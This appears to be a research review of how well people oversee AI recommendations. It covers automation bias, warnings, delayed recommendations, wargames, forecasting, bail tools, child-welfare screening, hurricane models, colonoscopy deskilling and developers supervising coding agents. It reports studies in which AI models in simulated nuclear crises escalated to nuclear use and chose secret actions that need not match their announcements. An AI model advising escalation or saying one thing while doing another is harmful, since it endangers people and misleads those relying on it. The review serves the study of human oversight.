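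Vicente and Matute's third experiment provides only weak evidence that the warning protected people after the AI was turned off, though it may have done so. They argue that it did because warned participants then performed about as well as the unassisted group, whereas unwarned participants performed significantly worse. But the test of the warning is the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants, and that difference was not statistically significant.

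The last row of the table matters more than the effect of the warnings. It shows that people who never saw a recommendation misclassified only 4% of these samples, so the task was easy, and seeing the AI's wrong answers raised the error rate about eightfold. Participants also knew that the AI made mistakes, but knowing how often a system is wrong is not enough to know which of its answers to reject. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group that had received no information gave the most accurate estimate but made the most errors.

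Vicente and Matute mention earlier experiments in which warnings failed, and say that nobody yet knows why warnings work in some tasks and not in others. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in the Greek study, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training has to show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing such training for teachers.

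### Withholding or delaying the recommendation

Since seeing a wrong answer does so much damage, a system could supply evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, call this a hypothesis-driven design and compared it with designs that recommend an answer. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words, some with deliberately misleading links, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The hypothesis-driven group explored the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers had prepared the GPT-4 output so that it was right 70% of the time.

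All five groups were about equally accurate. What changed was the amount of evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. Signal detection theory measures this threshold as

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes people spotted, *F* is the share of false themes they accepted, and *Z* converts each share to a position on the bell curve. A *c* of zero means no bias towards yes or no, and a higher value means people demand more evidence before saying yes. Compared with no AI, a bare recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, one with exploration tools by 0.21, and one with an explanation by 0.34. The hypothesis-driven design lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at spotting themes, but their *c* shifted just as much.

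Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on the decision. In their example, a forensic analyst with a lower threshold accuses more innocent people. An analyst watching for threats to a fuel supply might miss fewer of them. The estimated baseline for *c* was 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations seem to have moved participants towards balance and not past it. The hypothesis-driven design also took longer than the bare recommendation, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle compared with 28.9, without improving accuracy. The threshold describes how people judged the puzzles, not how often they caught GPT-4's mistakes.

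A less drastic option is to show the AI's recommendation only after reviewers have recorded their own judgement. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that enforces this order, then displays the two evaluations side by side and highlights the differences. This shows how to build such a process, but it is not evidence that the order improves decisions.

Related experiments on "cognitive forcing", cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, offer some support. Cognitive forcing techniques make people think harder about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that these techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. That finding covers several techniques, so it does not isolate the effect of committing to an answer first.

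The third warning experiment gives an indirect reason to expect a benefit from writing down an answer before seeing the AI's. On the same samples, participants without AI help were right about 96% of the time, while those with it were right only 65% to 68% of the time. People who had answered first would at least have had a correct answer to compare with the AI's, although they might still have given it up.

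In the same experiment, unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic error in 24% of cases after the researchers had switched the AI off, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. Officials who have worked with a forecasting system for years may also have learned its mistakes, in which case they will repeat them even when they make their first judgement without consulting it. A ministry could reduce this risk by taking the first judgement from someone who does not use the system.

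### Effort, pay and feedback

Small features of the process can change how often people intervene. In half of the greenhouse-gas trials, Beck and colleagues required anyone who marked a value as wrong to type in the right one. People then flagged fewer values. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so accuracy was similar with the requirement (68%) and without it (66%). The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

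The extra work had the same effect as a higher threshold for intervening, which does harm where missing an error is the worse mistake. Requiring officials to justify every override in writing, but not approvals, would probably have this effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations have one group decide whether a value is wrong and another find the right one.

Half of the participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already doing their best. Making the AI fail on all of the first three tables did not make people more careful with the next seven. Participants who were sceptical of AI, however, caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, measured only among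 the minority who had answered a survey a week earlier, so it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would help.

Seeing an obvious failure may briefly make people more careful. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before seeing an obvious failure and 40% afterwards.

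Giving reviewers feedback on their own results looks more promising. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 92%, but participants aimed their checks better and were more likely to understand what they found. Their confidence barely changed. The study had no group without feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice. Still, the result is consistent with Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback.

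### How much these remedies could achieve

None of these remedies has strong evidence. The largest gain in errors caught, 23 percentage points, followed feedback, but the study had only 36 participants and no comparison group. General warnings have better experimental support but less consistent results. The gain was about 13 points in one experiment and 3 when it was repeated. Written rationales have so far made people more compliant without improving their decisions. Explanations that expose a particular bias can prompt people to override the AI if they read them. The case for having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer rests mainly on the harm caused by seeing a wrong answer.

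Even the largest of these gains would do little for a very accurate system. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrides 3% of right answers, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and feedback raises the share of errors the reviewer catches from 28% to 51%. In the simple model of review, this raises the system accuracy below which the reviewer adds value from about 90% to about 94%. To help a system that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to wrongly override no more than about one right answer in 200. Most of these experiments, however, concentrated on missed errors rather than wrong overrides.

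The experiments also contained far more errors than a reviewer of a good system would see. Every mark shown to the Greek teachers was wrong, as were four of the seven scored greenhouse-gas values, two-thirds of the coding agent's solutions and one in six of the tissue recommendations. Reviewers who see one error in a hundred cases have much less reason to stay alert. In all of these tasks, the AI had also produced an answer to inspect, so the experiments measure errors of commission and provide almost no evidence about what happens when a system fails to raise an alert.

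As in the pooled experiments, the questions had known answers and little depended on the outcome. The Greek teachers earned €0.50 for charity, and one of the programmers said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Participants also mostly worked alone, whereas a minister's staff could call the port or ask a colleague who disagreed.

Most of the experiments used AI that was either simulated or much weaker than the systems of late 2026. This affects the kinds of error reviewers see more than how they react to a wrong answer, since a planted error is the same whatever produced it. Stronger systems seldom confuse two digits or copy a figure from the wrong year, so their remaining mistakes are more likely to require specialist knowledge to recognise. The greenhouse-gas reviewers caught errors of that kind less than a third of the time.

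## Experiments on strategic tasks: crises, forecasts and company strategy

Researchers cannot mark a crisis decision right or wrong as they can a greenhouse-gas figure, so they study strategic choices through wargames, forecasts of future events, board games that involve negotiation, and trials in real businesses. A full test of a centaur design would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, but most of the experiments closest to strategy omit at least one of these conditions.

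### Crises that people and AI played separately

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The experts and the models played separate games, so the study compared people alone with AI alone. Players advised the US president during a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and chose a response.

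GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Two smaller findings matter more for using a model as an adviser. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they became less likely to hold fire until fired upon. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no detectable difference to any model's choices, so a staff that used these models to imagine how a particular rival would behave would have learned very little.

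Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, so their results show where the models and the experts differed, but not who chose better. The direction of the difference also varies between games. In a Taiwan Strait game held in December 2023 and described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

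*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in much harsher crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with no human players. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next action and announced what they intended to do. They then secretly and simultaneously chose their actions, which did not have to match their announcements. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

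| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Won, games without a deadline | Won, games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |

(Win rates leave out games between two copies of the same model.)

Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other cases a random accident built into the game raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

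GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a ministry that tested an AI adviser only on scenarios without deadlines could get very different advice in a crisis with a time limit.

The game's design may have encouraged escalation. Payne gave the leaders characters and described one of them to the models as unpredictable. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which left little reason to concede. There were no human players, so the results can't show whether people would have done the same under those rules. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own AI-only game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argued that nobody yet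 knows what causes the escalation.

Instructions have some influence on how far AI models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple interventions by the user substantially reduced escalation. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced ChatGPT 4.0, playing Russia, in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. The AI used armed coastguard ships to block a Norwegian boarding party, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage, but never made a direct nuclear threat. Russia specialists found it more measured than the Kremlin. Its prompt included a penalty for escalation, which Wolfe thinks partly explains this restraint.

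If a prompt can change a model's output that much, whoever writes it is making part of the strategy. A minister who receives crisis options from an AI system needs to know what the system was instructed to prioritise, because an official or contractor may have made that choice months earlier.

### Military users with AI tools

In all these games, the AI was a player or an opponent, not an adviser. *The Prompt War* (2025) points out that researchers cannot run wargames mixing people and AI often enough to isolate what drives the AI's decisions, which may partly explain why evidence on AI advisers is scarce.

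The US Air Force has tested planning tools in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reported that in the second experiment machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI. The third experiment, in September 2025, measured the quality of plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the plans by military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. People took about 19 minutes to write a plan, and the AI tools were up to 90% faster.

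Despite the name of the series, these figures compare AI with people and do not measure how well the two work together. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, also gave reasons to interpret them cautiously. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new documents to absorb. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all those documents for its software. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options is one of 13 steps in producing a plan. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported invented output in other Air Force tests, though Ohlund's team saw none in this one.

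Better-controlled evidence on how future officers treat AI advice comes from experiments on a much smaller decision, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

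Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. Most of the time they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. The experiment therefore tested people alone and then with advice, but no actual AI system produced the advice.

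Cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the comparison group. They did so nearly twice as often when the source was extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the sources. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education can have this effect.

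Skill is another possible explanation. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance, so the comparison group had more reason to take advice. The three years between the two surveys could also matter, since the cadets had been exposed to chatbots for much longer. The experiment still suggests that telling reviewers how thoroughly a system has been tested can affect how much they rely on it, at least if they know the task.

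### Forecasts

Forecasts suit experiments better than crises because events eventually show who was right. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. They designed one assistant to advise like the best human forecasters and another to be overconfident and tend to neglect base rates (how often events of that kind happen). A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

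People with either of the stronger assistants, one good and one deliberately flawed, were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. When one question with an unusually large influence on the results was excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from something other than sound forecasting advice, perhaps the facts the models supplied or the extra thought they prompted. Everyone in the study, including the control group, had some AI help, so the study does not measure the gain over unaided forecasting.

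In a trial reported in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 executives and managers saw recent Nvidia share prices and predicted the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

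This experiment compared people working with AI to people working with other people. Everyone forecast the price of the same share over the same month, so there was only one outcome to test against, and optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate if the price had jumped. The rise in confidence is a safer finding because it does not depend on how the price moved. It is also more relevant to a minister, who may treat a conversation with an AI system as an independent second opinion, although Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction.

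### Advice to business owners

The managers lost nothing if their forecasts were wrong, but owners who took bad advice in a Kenyan trial could lose income. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners and randomly gave some of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. They tracked revenues and profits. The trial compared owners with AI to owners without it, and could not include an AI-only group because the software could not run the shops.

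The researchers could not detect any average effect from the adviser. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained just over 15% from it, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they selected different suggestions and carried them out differently. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the gap to the owners' judgement.

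This is some of the best evidence for a human contribution to strategy, because it comes from open-ended decisions with real money at stake. Apparently, only the stronger owners could tell which of the system's answers suited their business, which is the same ability that the simple model of review describes. However, the 15% and 8% figures come from dividing the sample, so they are less certain than the overall result. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current system would probably give fewer poor suggestions, which would help weaker owners most, but it would still lack any information an owner had left out of the conversation.

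### Advice in a game of alliances

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and then reveal them at the same time. Unlike the business trial, the game has rivals who respond to each decision and allies who may be lying. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that plays the full game and negotiates in ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

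Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. Forty-one people took part in twelve games, with two to five of them in each. Every turn, the software randomly gave each person move suggestions, message suggestions, both or neither. The researchers estimated how each kind of advice related to the territory a player gained or lost.

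Players did best with both suggested moves and suggested messages, and slightly better with suggested moves alone than with no advice. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. First-time players accepted about a third of the suggested moves, compared with 6% for experienced players, and both groups ignored nearly all the suggested messages. With advice, the novices were competitive with experienced players. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated before the end, whereas three or four usually are.

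The adviser thus appears to have produced augmentation. It is less clear whether the pair could match Cicero playing alone, because twelve games are too few to tell. Cicero won eight of them, but AI players filled every seat that people did not. If each person filled one seat, AI players held about half the seats and would have won about six games by chance.

The system's most telling weakness was that it sometimes recommended attacking a neighbour the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that it was pursuing the goals Cicero would have had in the player's position. It could not start from an instruction such as "ally with Germany". Today's general-purpose models can, so this particular fault is probably outdated. But a minister could still receive options that serve a purpose nobody in the ministry chose, and those options might look competent.

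Although Cicero was a weak adviser, AI has played Diplomacy with originality. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an experienced player describes how Diplodocus, a sister system built for games without talking, made moves with no tactical value to signal cooperation, and pushed into areas that were easier to defend while giving up others that people considered vital.

### Choosing what to try next

Research also tests whether setting a direction remains a human strength, because researchers must decide which experiments are worth running before they know the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill could not decide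 the outcome.

Each attempt had 40 hours on a single powerful chip. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt served as the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as that benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

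The experts could not use AI to design their experiments, so the study compared people alone with AI alone. At least in this field, the best models are already better than strong specialists at deciding what to try next once somebody has set the goal. This still counts heavily against the idea that machines will do the routine work while people keep choosing the direction. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

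The experts kept some advantages. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. One leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this finding offers only weak support for human judgement.

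A more important limit is that each task came with a score to maximise. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had known the scoring method, and with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The researchers did not test the ability to choose which problems are worth solving.

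In the fuel case, a system with this ability might be the best judge of which measures to try first once ministers had set the aim. But in the experiment it could try an idea, see the score within hours and try another. It would lose that advantage in the fuel case, because a government that has used up its reserve cannot test a second plan with the same fuel.

### What simulated stakes cannot show

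Wargame players have nothing important at stake. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing the survey. Some researchers suspect that this distance from real harm affects players' choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites John Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical costs of conflict. If Emery is right, the abstract format may account for some of the nuclear strikes in Payne's games, and human players might have launched some of them too.

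Real danger could affect people and AI differently. A general who orders a nuclear strike in a game might be too frightened to do so in a war. Nobody knows whether a model's recommendations would also change. The nuclear-policy scholar Tong Zhao, quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, suggested that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do. A wargame cannot test this, because its stakes are imaginary for both the person and the model. Similar behaviour in a wargame is therefore weak evidence that the two would behave similarly in a crisis.

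Games also compress time. Wolfe's five turns covered about a day. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players commanded forces with suggestions from two AI advisers and had 30 seconds for each decision. Such games cannot show whether a minister would notice over several months that a policy was failing.

The Kenyan trial avoided most of these problems because the owners risked their own incomes and lived with the results. It could measure the effect of advice only because hundreds of businesses made comparable decisions at the same time, which a government facing a fuel crisis cannot arrange.

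## Observation of systems in use: courts, storm forecasts, clinics and software

Judges, child-welfare workers, storm forecasters, doctors and programmers use AI recommendations in their daily work. They are trained, their mistakes can hurt people, and many have used the same system for months or years. Studies of them therefore reflect conditions in a ministry better than most experiments do.

The main weakness of these studies is that usually nobody finds out what would have happened under the option not taken. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have returned to court if released. Researchers can count how often judges override a recommendation, but they can't simply mark each override right or wrong. They also can't fill in the missing outcomes from the records of similar defendants who were released, because the judge may have jailed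 the others for reasons the data don't record.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show that comparisons between judges and an algorithm depend heavily on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which cannot be observed. Using bail data from a large American city, they first assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. A ministry that holds its fuel likewise cannot observe what releasing it would have done.

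### Courts

Judges in many American courts receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, reports that most of the tools that produce these scores use older statistical methods, not machine learning. It cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who would go on to misbehave and one who would not, the tools ranked the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

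The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses defendants' age and criminal history to score them. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases, chosen at random, but the researchers had it for all of them.

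| Outcome | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose signature release, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended signature release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation, so high agreement is weak evidence that a tool has any influence. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

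Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the researchers can compare how often it happened in the randomly assigned groups. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. Subtracting the share whom the judge released on a signature and who behaved well leaves the share who received cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers don't know the starting share, but it cancels out when they compare the groups.

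Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the tool automatically would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have given worse results. The trial had no cases that an algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could estimate only a range for these comparisons.

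Angelova and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about judges. In the city they studied, judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 80% the algorithm rated safest. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the records of more lenient judges.

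On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin analysis treated the tool's harshness as a fault, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. How much risk justifies detention is a value judgement. The studies also covered different tools and judges.

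The remaining 10% of judges, about six people in a sample that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put at 62, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for similar defendants, so Angelova and colleagues think they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for serious violence while on release.

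This supports the argument that people can know things a system does not, but most of the judges also had such information and used it badly. The skilled judges had about as many years of experience as the others, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. A ministry could not have identified them by seniority, and it would have too few decisions to identify them by results.

Public accountability did not make the judges more accurate either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

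A tool's influence can also fade. After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the change, said judges were returning to their earlier habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the effect of a sentencing tool in Virginia also declined over time, and they find little sign that judges rely too heavily on such tools.

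These judges came to rely less on the tools, whereas military writers fear a drift towards a minotaur, in which the machine directs the humans. The judges' habits and authority predated the tools, and in sentencing they also had aims, such as punishment, that a risk score leaves out. Officials who join a ministry after it has adopted a forecasting system will have no earlier habits to return to.

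A recommendation can influence a decision by changing how much blame the decision-maker risks. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

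### Child welfare

The best field evidence that experienced staff can catch a system's errors comes from a technical fault in a tool for screening child-abuse reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of harm to the children. It marked the highest-risk reports as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

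The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers did use the tool, investigating 71% of the reports that qualified as mandatory after its introduction, compared with 58% of those that would have qualified before. But they were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families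 in that range.

Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference shows some ability to recognise errors. Some of the investigations into mistakenly marked reports may also have been justified for reasons the tool did not consider.

A score counts as "wrong" in this study if it differs from what the model should have calculated, even if it was not wrong about the child. Some scores differed only because information about a family had changed since the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign faulty scores at random, so they cannot establish which features of the hotline helped, but they suggest two. Workers could hear the caller and look up the original records, which often contained the correct information, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool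 existed. In the theory of oversight, these correspond to independent knowledge of the case and the skill to use it.

A ministry could preserve the first advantage by giving its reviewers direct access to port engineers and raw shipping data. The second advantage will disappear as staff retire unless their replacements also learn to forecast without the system.

### Storm forecasts

Weather forecasts don't have the problem of missing outcomes, because a storm follows the same path whatever anyone predicts. Researchers can score every forecast within days.

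Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center are among the most experienced users of computer models anywhere. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that Google DeepMind's AI model had nonetheless predicted storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September 2026, by up to 30% at five days. The model and the official forecasts were about equal on storm strength.

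This comparison is between AI alone and experts who can see AI output. The center began using DeepMind's model experimentally in 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *How AI speed and human insight make hurricane forecasts more accurate*), so the official forecast comes from a human-AI pair. For tracks, the pair has not achieved complementarity. It may still have achieved augmentation, but measuring that would require a comparison with forecasters who work without AI.

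The forecasters would have matched the model's accuracy if they had copied its latest track each time. Their own judgement therefore seems to have made their forecasts less accurate, provided the latest run reached them before their deadline. They also had to decide how far to trust a new model before they knew how well it would do that season. Its first season was encouraging but less dramatic. According to the Insurance Institute of Canada's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026), the center's own review found that in 2025 the model "slightly outperformed" official track forecasts between 12 and 72 hours ahead.

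The 30% figure is the largest gap and comes from only part of one season. An average error can also hide an occasional bad miss. A track forecast does not settle when a city should evacuate, because that depends on how many needless evacuations people will tolerate to avoid a late one. In the fuel case, the evidence suggests that a minister should be slow to overrule a well-tested system on when a storm will reach the port.

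### Clinics and the loss of skill

Working with AI may also make people worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for automation in general. The most discussed evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

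The researchers looked only at examinations without AI and compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics replied that something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The patients could also have differed, since the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

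When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. This is a further reason for caution, because if the doctors had merely come to depend on the system, they might be expected to do at least as well as before when it was switched on. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

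The study therefore gives reason for concern but does not prove lasting skill loss. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year, then compare how all of them perform without it. A ministry could run a smaller version by having its analysts forecast tanker arrivals without the system a few times a year and tracking their accuracy.

### Software

Programmers have gone further than the other professions in letting AI act. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI agents that plan and carry out coding tasks.

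Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, agreed a plan with the agent and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. When it finished, they skimmed its summaries and took a good plan as a sign of good work and passing tests as a sign of correct code. They tended to trust the agent when they did not know a technology. One developer became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although two systems with the same weakness would also give similar answers.

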